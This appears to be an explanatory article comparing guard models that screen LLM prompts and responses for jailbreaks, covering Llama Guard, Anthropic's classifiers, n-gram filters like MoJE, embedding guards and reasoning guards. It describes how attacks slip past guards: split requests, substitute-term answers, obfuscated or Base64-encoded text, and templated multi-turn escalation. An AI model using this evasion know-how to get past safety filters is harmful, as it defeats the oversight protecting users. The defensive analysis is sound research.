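# External guard models against jailbreaks: n-gram filters, reasoning-based guards, universal guardrails and lifelong agent guardrails compared

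## What is a guard model, and how is its performance measured?

A guard model, or guardrail, is a classifier that runs alongside a large language model and checks its inputs or outputs for harmful content. If the guard flags text as harmful, the surrounding system blocks it, usually by showing a stock refusal instead of an answer. The guard has its own weights or rules, so a developer can retrain or replace it without changing the model it protects. Guards range from classifiers that do little more than count words to language models with billions of parameters.

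Developers build guards to catch both plain requests for harmful help and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give harmful help that it would otherwise refuse. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, describes prompts written by hand, prompts refined automatically by a search algorithm or a second language model, prompts that disguise the intent of a request, and attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. A universal jailbreak is a single attack method that works for many different harmful requests. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from the AI company Anthropic, treats universal jailbreaks as the greatest risk, because an attacker who has one can reuse it for each new question.

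### Why a model that refuses still gets a guard

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but that training has gaps, and a guard adds a second obstacle. When a guard is in place, Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard lets the text through and the protected model still produces the harmful answer, so the attacker needs a single prompt that gets past both.

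In Anthropic's own tests, its first generation of guards cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. But if a disguise that fools the model also tends to fool the guard, the combined failure rate of the model and guard will be higher than the product of their separate rates.

Guards are also practical because retraining a large model to resist a new attack is slow and may change its behaviour elsewhere, while a guard has one narrow job. A guard also works with models whose weights are closed. IBM, for example, designed its Granite Guardian models to run with any language model, open or proprietary. But Anthropic's first guards raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

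### Where a guard can sit

A guard can check the prompt before the protected model runs. Blocking a prompt at this stage avoids the computation needed to generate an answer, but the guard can assess only the request. A guard on the response checks the answer itself, which helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful reply. It must either hold the text back until the check is finished or check the text as it appears. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), one version of Qwen3Guard, a guard family from the Chinese company Alibaba, classifies each token (a word or piece of a word) during generation. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes some guards that also read the reasoning a model writes before its final answer.

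Prompt and response checks catch different jailbreak attempts. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten published attacks against several models with filters on both prompts and responses. When one attack disguised requests to Llama 3.1 8B as programming tasks, Llama Guard flagged 56% of the prompts and 61% of the responses. Only 20% of attempts passed both checks.

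Checking the prompt and the response separately leaves a gap, because neither check covers the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this gap in Anthropic's earlier guards. The first splits a request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces that the model puts back together. The second gets the model to answer in substitute terms, so that the response looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the prompt. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the response alongside the prompt as the response is generated.

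Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of guards and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by more than half. The drop could be luck, since the older rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. The exchange classifier also took about 50% more compute to run. A stronger argument for it than these counts, it seems to me, is that a guard cannot decode an answer whose meaning depends on the prompt unless it sees the prompt.

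With an agent, a language model that can call tools such as a browser or a database, a guard can also check an action before the software carries it out. IBM describes using Granite Guardian to check an agent's function calls at intermediate steps for invalid calls and invented details. These are errors rather than attacks, but a guard against attacks can run at the same point. The stakes differ from those of a chat because an agent can do things that a later refusal does not undo, such as deleting a file.

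### Llama Guard and the direct classifier

A direct classifier gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. Most later guards of this type are modeled on Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Before it, developers who wanted a filter mostly used tools made for moderating online comments. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected in *Llama Guard* that these tools enforced fixed policies and did not distinguish between what a user asks and what an AI system answers.

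They took Llama 2 7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further on examples of one task. Each input to the guard has four parts:

- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI system's
- a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what each one covers
- the conversation
- the required output format

The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. The first output token is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories the text violates. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token also serves as a score between 0 and 1.

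Meta's safety testers labelled a modest set of 13,997 prompts, each with a response, and the developers trained the guard on three quarters of them. Only 89 of the prompts fell under suicide and self-harm. To make the guard follow the list of categories in its input rather than a memorised one, the developers removed categories at random from some training inputs. In others, they removed the category that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe".

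This gave the guard some ability to follow a new policy without retraining. On a test set built around OpenAI's moderation categories, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in its input, and 0.872 with a few examples added. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.856. The score summarises precision and recall over all thresholds (these terms are explained below). Inan and colleagues also cautioned that the fine-tuning data were all in English and that the guard, as a language model, might follow instructions hidden in the text it was judging.

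By 2026, Llama Guard 4 had replaced the original. It has 12 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Meta released it in April 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) compares it with most of the other guards in the table below. NVIDIA was a partner in that comparison, which included its own guards. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* announced Shieldstral, a newer guard, on 4 August 2026.

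| Guard | Developer | How the verdict comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | "safe" or "unsafe", then categories |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | Alibaba | a written safety label |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | a label, with reasoning switched on or off |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | IBM | yes or no to a criterion supplied by the user, with or without reasoning |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and 120B | OpenAI | reasoning about a policy supplied by the user, then a label |
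| Shieldstral 3B | Mistral | a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" |

Most of these models still share Llama Guard's basic design. The larger change is that several now take the policy as input each time they run. Shieldstral, for example, receives a yes/no question about the content, and a developer changes the policy by changing the question. The other change is optional reasoning before the verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends reasoning where policies change quickly or examples are scarce, and where an explained label matters more than speed.

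### Harmful content and attack form

A prompt can be called harmful because it asks for something harmful or because it has the form of an attack, with the disguises and odd instructions typical of jailbreaks. Either can occur without the other. For example, a blunt request for help with a burglary has harmful content but isn't written as an attack, and a harmless question about soup can be wrapped in a well-known jailbreak template.

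The original Llama Guard categories cover only content. Meta later released a separate product, Prompt Guard, to detect the form of an attack, and released its second version alongside Llama Guard 4 (SecurityWeek, *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools*). The two kinds of detector can perform very differently on the same attack. When Xin and colleagues tested their programming-style attack, OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for harmful content, flagged 5% of the prompts aimed at Llama 3.1 8B, while Prompt Guard flagged all of them. This doesn't prove that Prompt Guard is the better filter, because the detection rate doesn't measure how often it would flag an unusual but harmless programming question.

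Guard models differ in whether they separate jailbreak detection from the detection of unsafe content. Qwen3Guard lists "Jailbreak" as a ninth category alongside violence, self-harm and copyright violation. Stepanov and Smechov (2026) train jailbreak detection as a separate task in *Opir*, a family of small guards, and Wang and Li (2025) put unsafe content and manipulation of the model in different risk classes in *OpenGuardrails*.

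Merged labels can distort comparisons. The criterion that Artificial Analysis wrote for Granite Guardian says to block jailbreak attempts, but the policy it wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard does not mention them. A harmless question in a jailbreak template would therefore violate the first set of instructions but not the second, even though both guards were scored against the same labels. The effect on the scores is hard to estimate, but a gap of a point or two between such guards should be given little weight.

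### Recall, false positives and precision

Every measure of a guard's accuracy starts from four counts: harmful items flagged, harmful items missed, harmless items flagged and harmless items passed.

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the guard flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Some sources report specificity, which is 100% minus this rate.
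- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

Precision depends on how common attacks are, unlike recall, which is calculated only from attacks, and the false positive rate, which is calculated only from harmless prompts. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its guard has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The guard catches 900 attacks but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged prompts are attacks, so precision is about 8%.

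| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 0.15 |
| 0.38% | 900 | about 3,800 | 19% | 0.32 |
| 0.05% | 900 | about 500 | 64% | 0.75 |

The two lower rates come from real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first generation of guards, reports 0.38% extra refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. That figure includes any real attacks it flagged, so it slightly overstates the false positive rate. The 90% recall and the one attack per thousand prompts are assumptions for the example.

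A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would hide nearly all of this difference. With 1,000 of each, the guard with a 1% false alarm rate raises ten false alarms and has an F1 score of 0.942, while the guard with a 0.05% rate scores 0.947. On the million prompts above, the same guards score 0.15 and 0.75. An F1 score therefore means little without the share of harmful items in the test set, and published averages often combine test sets with very different shares. Artificial Analysis used both ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot traffic in which about 7% of the prompts are toxic, and XSTest, in which 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe.

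The choice of harmless examples matters as much as their number. A guard that relies on keywords will correctly pass small talk but wrongly flag questions like how to kill a mosquito. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard WildGuard had an overall F1 of 84.83, just below the best score of 84.91, yet it wrongly flagged about 23% of a set of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous. Llama Guard 4 flagged about 7% of them but did worse on the mixed tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training sets with too few such prompts. Xin and colleagues address it in testing by pairing each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic.

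Small test sets also can't measure low false-alarm rates precisely. If a guard raises no false alarms on 417 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, by the usual statistical rule for zero events. Distinguishing a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.5% takes many thousands of harmless prompts, so the most useful false-alarm figures tend to come from companies with live traffic.

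### Thresholds and unfamiliar data

If a guard produces a score, the developer chooses a threshold and blocks everything above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so comparing two guards at their default thresholds may only show that one developer was more cautious than the other. In their first comparison, Cunningham and colleagues instead set the thresholds so that the guards refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges.

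Researchers commonly deal with this in two ways. One is to report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds and is the score Inan and colleagues used. The other is to report recall at 1% false positives, which is the share of harmful items the guard catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless ones. This second measure is closer to what a busy service needs, and it is better suited to testing whether written reasoning still helps when false alarms must be rare. Both measures require a score, so they can't be used on a guard that returns only a label and therefore has a single operating point.

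A score is also less trustworthy on unfamiliar input. Out-of-distribution testing uses data from sources or attack types that were absent from the guard's training data. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts held back from its own dataset and 0.626 on ToxicChat. Some of that drop doesn't reflect the guard's skill, because ToxicChat has its own definition of toxicity and far fewer harmful items, which lowers this particular score for any imperfect classifier. Still, held-back items from the same source are an easier test than out-of-distribution data.

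A change of format can hurt a guard model's performance more than a change of topic. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) further trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases that they had rewritten as prompts, responses, conversations and agent logs. Its F1 on a separate benchmark of agent logs rose by almost 57 points, so the unmodified guard cannot have scored above about 43. Its results on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed. For every public guard they tested, stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by more than 30 points on average in at least one unfamiliar format, so a threshold tuned on chat prompts may be nearly meaningless on agent logs.

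### Attackers who adapt

Even a good out-of-distribution test measures average recall on a fixed list of attacks, whereas a real attacker chooses the prompts, sees which ones fail and tries again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past a guard with 90% recall, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance may be lower if the guard stops every variant of a weak idea, or much higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

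The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their aim despite the defence. The pass rate counts attempts that the guard fails to flag, whether or not the protected model then gives a harmful answer. Getting past the guard is often easier than getting a harmful answer, because the disguises that evade a guard can also confuse the model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a test of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two attacks suggests that further search could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

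For this reason Anthropic relies heavily on red-teaming, in which people try to break the guarded system and adjust their methods as they go. Its testers had to find one strategy that drew detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a serious vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. They report the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries and the hours of work each one took. Against the older pair of guards, four strategies drew answers that detailed to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the testers' own estimates. Against the exchange classifier, one strategy did, after 100 hours.

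These numbers depend on who is attacking. For a later version of the system, no participant in the paid programme found a strategy that made it answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

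## How does an n-gram filter work, and which attacks does it miss?

An n-gram filter is a direct classifier that judges a prompt by counting its n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, characters or tokens. For example, "ignore" is a one-word n-gram and "ignore the" is a two-word one. Email spam filters have worked in much the same way for decades. The method also suits jailbreaks because many of them are copies or light edits of templates that people share online, so they have words in common. An n-gram filter doesn't need a graphics processor (GPU), and the fastest ones classify a prompt in a few milliseconds. But it has no information about language beyond the counts from its own training data.

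### From text to a score

A developer first decides whether to split the text into words, at the spaces, or into smaller units. Using characters gives far fewer distinct units than using words and makes the filter less sensitive to misspellings, because a long word with one wrong letter still shares most of its three-letter sequences with the correct spelling. Language model tokenizers, which split text into frequent word pieces, fall between the two.

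The software then gives every n-gram in the training prompts its own column in a table. Each prompt becomes a row of counts, nearly all of them zero. An n-gram that never occurred in training has no column, so the software ignores it in new prompts.

Raw counts give a lot of room to words like "the" that occur everywhere. Many filters therefore use TF-IDF, short for term frequency-inverse document frequency, which multiplies each count by a measure of how rare the n-gram is:

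TF-IDF = (count in this prompt) × log(N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of training prompts and n is the number of them that contain the n-gram. A word found in every training prompt gets log 1, which is zero. TF-IDF does not depend on which prompts are harmful, so a rare word can get a large value even if it is useless for detecting attacks, and the classifier has to learn which n-grams are useful.

The simplest common classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each value in the row by a learned weight, adds the results to a fixed starting value to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). The main alternative is boosted trees, often built with XGBoost or LightGBM. Each tree is a short series of yes/no tests on the counts, such as whether "pretend" occurs more than once, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can respond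 to combinations, for example by treating "ignore" as suspicious only when "instructions" is also present.

This example uses invented numbers. A filter trained on 10,000 prompts checks the harmless prompt "Pretend you are a pirate and ignore grammar rules".

| Word | Training prompts with the word | Rarity factor | Learned weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretend | 100 | 4.61 | +0.40 | +1.84 |
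| ignore | 200 | 3.91 | +0.45 | +1.76 |
| rules | 400 | 3.22 | +0.25 | +0.80 |
| you | 5,000 | 0.69 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| grammar | 50 | 5.30 | −0.20 | −1.06 |
| pirate | 0 | none | none | 0 |

Suppose the remaining words have a weight of zero. The contributions add up to about 3.4, and with a starting value of −2.6 the total is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the prompt. It would give the same score to the same words in any other order. Two-word n-grams would help, since "ignore grammar" could have a different weight from "ignore rules", but only if that phrase appeared in the training data.

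### MoJE: one small classifier for each set of attacks

The best-known filter of this kind is MoJE, short for Mixture of Jailbreak Experts, which Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024), in *MoJE*, developed at IBM Research. They collected 2,690 attack prompts in four sets:

- 512 plain harmful requests
- 512 prompts that append a machine-generated string of odd characters to those requests
- 1,000 attempts to get a secret password out of a model in an online game called Gandalf
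- 666 jailbreak templates from Reddit, Discord and other sites

They compared these with 59,148 harmless prompts. About 88% of those came from Alpaca, a collection of short instructions written by a language model, and most of the rest were messages from real conversations with GPT-4.

MoJE trains a separate classifier, or expert, on each attack set together with the harmless prompts. Its main version counts only single words, without TF-IDF, and treats each punctuation mark as a word because some attacks rely on strings of punctuation. Each expert uses either logistic regression or XGBoost, whichever did better on a score that favours precision over recall.

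At run time, all four experts score the prompt. MoJE outputs the highest score if it is at least 0.5, and the average of the four otherwise. That average is always below 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.5 MoJE flags a prompt whenever at least one expert does.

Longer n-grams didn't help much. Single words gave 30,298 columns and a recall of 0.904. Word pairs alone gave 271,703 columns, but recall fell to 0.797, presumably because most pairs are too rare to learn from. Character pairs reached 0.876 with only 4,966 columns. Replacing the single-word counts with TF-IDF values lowered recall slightly, to 0.880.

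| Guard | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MoJE | 0.904 | 0.966 |
| One XGBoost classifier trained on all the data | 0.880 | 0.971 |
| One logistic regression trained on all the data | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector | 0.570 | 0.686 |
| Llama Guard | 0.360 | 0.951 |

The table suggests that dividing MoJE into experts contributes little. The test set held roughly 540 attacks, so MoJE caught about 13 more than the single XGBoost classifier, but it also raised about three more false alarms. Most of the gap between MoJE and Llama Guard comes from training on these particular sources, which the single classifiers were also trained on.

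The comparison with Llama Guard heavily favours MoJE. Cornacchia and colleagues trained MoJE on 80% of the collection and tested on the other 20%, so it had seen prompts from every source in the test. They acknowledge that they don't know what the rival guards were trained on. The training and test sets may also share requests, because the prompts with odd characters repeat the plain harmful requests. A random split can put a request in the training data and its altered copy in the test, and the paper describes no step to prevent this. More than a third of the attacks also fall outside Llama Guard's purpose, because they are attempts to extract a game password, which violates none of its harm categories.

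The ranking reverses in the paper's tests on unfamiliar data. On two sets of harmful questions not used in training, MoJE's four experts caught 7% of the attacks in AART and none in AttaQ, while Llama Guard caught 84% and 85%. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe questions use similar words, MoJE caught none of the unsafe ones and Llama Guard caught 78%. MoJE's recall rose again after the developers trained additional experts on the new sets.

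### How false alarms add up

Each new expert can only add to the prompts MoJE flags, both harmful and harmless. If k experts each have false positive rate f and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Four experts that each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless prompts would together flag about 2%, and twenty would flag about 9.5%. If the errors never overlap, the combined rate is the sum of the individual rates, and if all the experts make the same mistakes, it stays at 0.5%.

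MoJE's published recall and precision imply about 17 false alarms among nearly 12,000 harmless test prompts, or roughly 0.15%. That rate is low for four experts combined, partly because all four learned from the same harmless prompts and the tuning favoured precision. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same collections as the training ones, and real users' prompts may be less like those in Alpaca.

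With one attack per thousand prompts, as in the earlier example, MoJE would still raise about 1,450 false alarms for every 904 attacks it caught, so fewer than 40% of its flags would be correct. The developers could offset the extra false alarms from adding experts by increasing each expert's threshold, but each expert would then catch fewer attacks.

### Familiar, obfuscated and unseen prompts

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, using 43,523 prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them malicious. They trained several n-gram classifiers that run on an ordinary processor (CPU), using TF-IDF values plus eight simple measurements such as prompt length and the share of capital letters. For comparison, they fine-tuned three neural models: Google's Gemma-2-2B, the smaller DeBERTa-v3, and Mamba-130M, a compact model that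 processes text in sequence.

The comparison has three regimes. The first, for familiar data, mixes all nine sources and splits the mixture at random. The second, for obfuscated data, alters the same prompts, both harmful and harmless, with character substitutions, typing errors and invisible characters. The third, for unseen sources, uses four sources for training and the other five for testing.

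| Classifier | F1, familiar | F1, obfuscated | Recall, unseen sources | F1, unseen sources | Delay (ms) | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, words | 0.964 | 0.910 | 0.270 | 0.424 | 3.4 | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.260 | 0.412 | 49.4 | $2.77 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.684 | 0.479 | 0.645 | 27.5 | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.974 | 0.687 | 0.665 | 0.795 | 48.5 | $13.54 |
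| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 24.3 | $6.80 |

The support vector machine in the first row, like logistic regression, classifies by adding up weighted values, but it is trained by a different rule. The costs are estimates from measured delays and list prices for cloud computers.

On familiar data, the choice of classifier hardly affects detection performance. LightGBM scores within a point of Gemma at about a fifth of the cost, but on a CPU it took as long as Gemma did on a high-end GPU. The support vector machine is both much faster and much cheaper. The classifiers may perform similarly partly because the sources are easy to tell apart. In a side experiment, a logistic regression limited to the ten most informative n-grams reached an F1 score of 0.784 on this data, compared with 0.697 for flagging everything.

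More surprisingly, LightGBM beat Gemma by 26 points on obfuscated text. Gemma missed 44% of the attacks, while DeBERTa flagged so many prompts that its precision was barely better than chance. Character n-grams may explain the filters' success, since an altered word keeps many of its fragments. The support vector machine that counted characters scored 0.933, compared with 0.910 for the one that counted words.

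But an appendix to the same paper gives LightGBM an F1 score of 0.35 on obfuscated text, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from the higher score. The paper lists a separate training set of obfuscated prompts, so the higher score may come from a filter trained on obfuscated text and the lower one from a filter trained on clean text. If so, the 26-point lead may partly reflect a difference in training data. Until someone repeats the test, the lead is weak evidence that n-gram filters work on kinds of obfuscation absent from their training data.

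Every n-gram classifier had an F1 score below 0.43 on prompts from unseen sources. This test set contains 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 0.985. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged nearly everything, including all 100 harmless prompts, and scored 0.984. Precision is close to 1 for almost any classifier on such a set, so recall, the share of attacks caught, is more useful. LightGBM caught about a quarter of the attacks.

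Two problems weaken the case that Mamba's recall of 97.5% makes for neural guards. First, Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. Second, Majhi and colleagues used a single version of Mamba in all three regimes and described its specialised training data only as jailbreak and obfuscated prompts, so it is unclear whether it had already seen the five test sources. Such exposure can raise scores considerably. Gemma's F1 score on this same test set rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when they trained it on the mixture of all nine sources instead.

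The four training sources consist largely of jailbreak templates, while held-out sources such as AdvBench and HarmBench mostly list plain harmful requests. The filter therefore learned to recognize the form of an attack and was then tested on harmful content without that form. This is a real gap, but the protected model may well refuse many plain requests on its own, so the harm from these misses is probably smaller than the recall suggests. The test is weaker evidence of how the filter would handle a new way of disguising a request.

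Majhi and colleagues found a similar result in a small experiment on 500 five-turn conversations. They wrote the conversations from fixed templates, each moving gradually from an innocent question to a known attack. LightGBM flagged all 500, usually by the second turn. The word-counting support vector machine flagged 96%, but in 71% of the conversations it did so only at the last turn, which repeated the attack word for word. LightGBM probably did well largely because the templates repeated the same wording, as Majhi and colleagues acknowledge, so an attacker who varied the phrasing could expect a different result.

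### Confident mistakes

If a guard misses an attack but gives it an uncertain score, a second check can still catch it. The n-gram classifiers often gave missed attacks confident scores instead. Majhi and colleagues report that LightGBM passed 72% of the attacks from unseen sources as harmless with high confidence, meaning a score more than 0.15 away from 0.5. They call this confident miscalibration.

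The 72% appears too high, based on the paper's own figures. It corresponds to 2,307 missed attacks, but Mamba caught 397 of these in GuardChain, a pipeline that passes LightGBM's doubtful cases to Mamba. Those 397 must have had doubtful scores, so LightGBM was confidently wrong on at most 1,910 attacks, which is still a majority (60%) of all the attacks.

In the invented filter above, if a prompt consists entirely of words that were absent from training, every contribution is zero and only the starting value of −2.6 remains, which gives a probability of 0.07. The filter has no information about this prompt, yet gives it the same score as a prompt with good evidence of being safe. A boosted-tree classifier can behave similarly, because a prompt that contains none of the telltale words fails every test for them and is grouped with the harmless training prompts.

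A larger vocabulary doesn't solve the problem if it comes from the same sources. In the side experiment with logistic regression, increasing the number of n-grams from 500 to 20,000 raised the F1 score on familiar data from 0.935 to 0.962 but lowered it on unseen sources from 0.392 to 0.303. The additional n-grams were probably specific to the training sources, so they helped the classifier recognise those sources rather than attacks in general.

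Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed attacks, but if most of them score close to zero, a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag many harmless prompts. The developer would also need examples of the new attacks to choose the threshold, and it would make more sense to use those examples to retrain the filter.

### Style instead of intent

N-gram filters can also make mistakes on words that appeared often in their training data. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF values to detect harmful responses and examined the n-grams with the largest weights. None of the 50 n-grams that most strongly indicated a successful jailbreak referred to anything harmful. About a third were phrases typical of instructions, such as "start by" and "here are". The n-grams that indicated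 a safe response included "unfortunately", which is common in refusals, and "therefore", which is common in essays.

These weights lead to predictable errors. In one case the model declined to help write a threatening message, then listed support services after the phrase "here are some resources", and the filter scored the response as a successful jailbreak. The filter can also miss harmful answers written as a story or a description, because they lack instructional phrases. Of the 16 successful jailbreaks of the small model DistilGPT2, only three contained any of four typical instructional phrases.

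The study is small, with only four successful jailbreaks to detect for the Gemma model. Its labels may also exaggerate the effect. Luo and Gowda labelled responses with simple automatic rules, one of which looked for harmful or instruction-like text. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to associate instructions with harm even if the real association were weaker.

Still, the results on other models are consistent with the filter learning a style. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A filter trained on responses from one small Qwen model reached 0.95 on a larger model of the same family but only 0.52 on Gemma. If the filter had learned to recognise harmful content, it should have mattered less which model wrote the text.

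Filters on prompts can pick up similar associations. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreak prompts often mention OpenAI, ethics and guidelines, because many of them argue with the rules the model is supposed to follow. Those words are useful evidence in a collection of known jailbreaks, but a student asking about the ethics policies of AI companies would use them too.

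In the same study, Hawkins and colleagues tested whether a classifier can detect a type of jailbreak missing from its training data. They sorted jailbreaks by strategy, such as role play or appeals to ethics, and withheld one type at a time. Recall on the withheld types ranged from 92% for ethical appeals, the type least like the others, to 100% for two closely related types. The results are encouraging, but they come only from BERT, a neural text model fine-tuned for the task, so they don't show how well an n-gram filter would do.

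They also contrast with DeBERTa's 48% recall on unseen sources (DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT). The two studies used different data, so the gap may have several causes. One possible cause is that withholding a strategy is an easier test than withholding a source, since prompts from the same collection can share vocabulary, length and formatting that a classifier can exploit even when their strategies differ.

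### What sentence embeddings change

One way around the missing columns is a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a whole text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A word missing from the guard's training data can still affect the result, because the network learned about it, or about its pieces, from a much larger body of text. The classifier that takes the embedding as input can stay as small as before.

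Reflex-Guard (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) is designed to run locally. It first searches the prompt for text in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits, and decodes any it finds. A network with 33 million parameters then computes a vector for each token and averages them into a single vector of 384 numbers. A light classifier, such as logistic regression or XGBoost, turns that vector into a probability of harm, and the guard blocks the prompt if the probability is at least 0.25.

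Ahmed and colleagues report a recall of 95.9% on 30,568 prompts from five sources and a delay of 37.6 milliseconds, compared with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2. Most of the 37.6 milliseconds is spent computing the embedding, so a simple n-gram filter is still several times faster.

An encoded request produces an embedding much like that of harmless text, so the classifier can't detect it reliably unless the request is decoded first. With decoding, Reflex-Guard caught all the Base64 prompts in the test. But decoding depends on the developer having anticipated the encoding, much as an n-gram filter depends on prior examples of the vocabulary. The rule for detecting encoded text also has to be stricter than the paper's formula, which would match any English word of four letters or more.

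Embeddings don't always improve on word counts. Hawkins and colleagues found that, on known types of jailbreak, LightGBM had a recall of 93% with TF-IDF values and 78% with embeddings from a BERT model that they had not fine-tuned. When attacks reuse known wording, the exact words are good evidence, and general-purpose embeddings may lose some of it. Fine-tuning the whole BERT model raised recall to 98%, so the lower recall came from the general-purpose embeddings rather than from neural networks as such.

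Reflex-Guard also had trouble detecting DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into pieces and places them in a harmless-looking template. These prompts scored so low that Ahmed and colleagues had to lower the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 to detect them well. At 0.03, the guard blocks a prompt even when its classifier gives it a 97% chance of being harmless. They propose adjusting the threshold to the expected type of attack, and the preprocessing step already looks for phrases typical of such templates, including claims to be a researcher. Real researchers also use those phrases, so they would face the lower threshold too.

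## How is a guard model trained to reason before it decides?

N-gram filters and embedding classifiers judge a prompt by its resemblance to labelled examples, so they do badly on attacks that resemble none of them. A reasoning-based guard is a language model that writes a short analysis of the text before giving its verdict. Developers expect it to rely less on similar examples because it can work out what a request would lead to and compare that with a rule. A person can also check the analysis for mistakes, which is impossible when the guard only outputs "unsafe".

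*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to download Netflix shows without paying. A guard trained only on examples of violence and weapons has seen no similar requests. But a reasoning-based guard can work out that the request breaks a rule if its instructions include one against copyright violations.

Writing the analysis first can change the verdict because a language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A direct classifier must give its verdict in the first token. If a reasoning-based guard has already written "the user wants to avoid paying for a copyrighted film", that sentence can inform its verdict, though a wrong sentence can also lead to a wrong verdict.

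### GuardReasoner: from labels to written reasoning

Publicly available safety datasets contain labels but rarely explanations. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) therefore used GPT-4o to write the missing reasoning for examples from four existing training sets.

| Source | Examples with reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTrain | 86,759 | 68% |
| BeaverTails | 27,186 | 21% |
| Aegis | 10,798 | 8% |
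| ToxicChat | 2,801 | 2% |

For each example, GPT-4o received the user's prompt, the AI system's response and the target labels, and was told to write small reasoning steps that led consistently to those labels. This produced 127,544 examples with 460,659 steps, between three and four per example. Because GPT-4o knew the labels in advance, its steps justify them rather than record how anyone arrived at them. When a label is wrong, GPT-4o will usually have argued for it anyway, and the guard learns from that argument too.

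Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, to produce the reasoning followed by three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

L = −E[log P(R, Y | I, X, S)]

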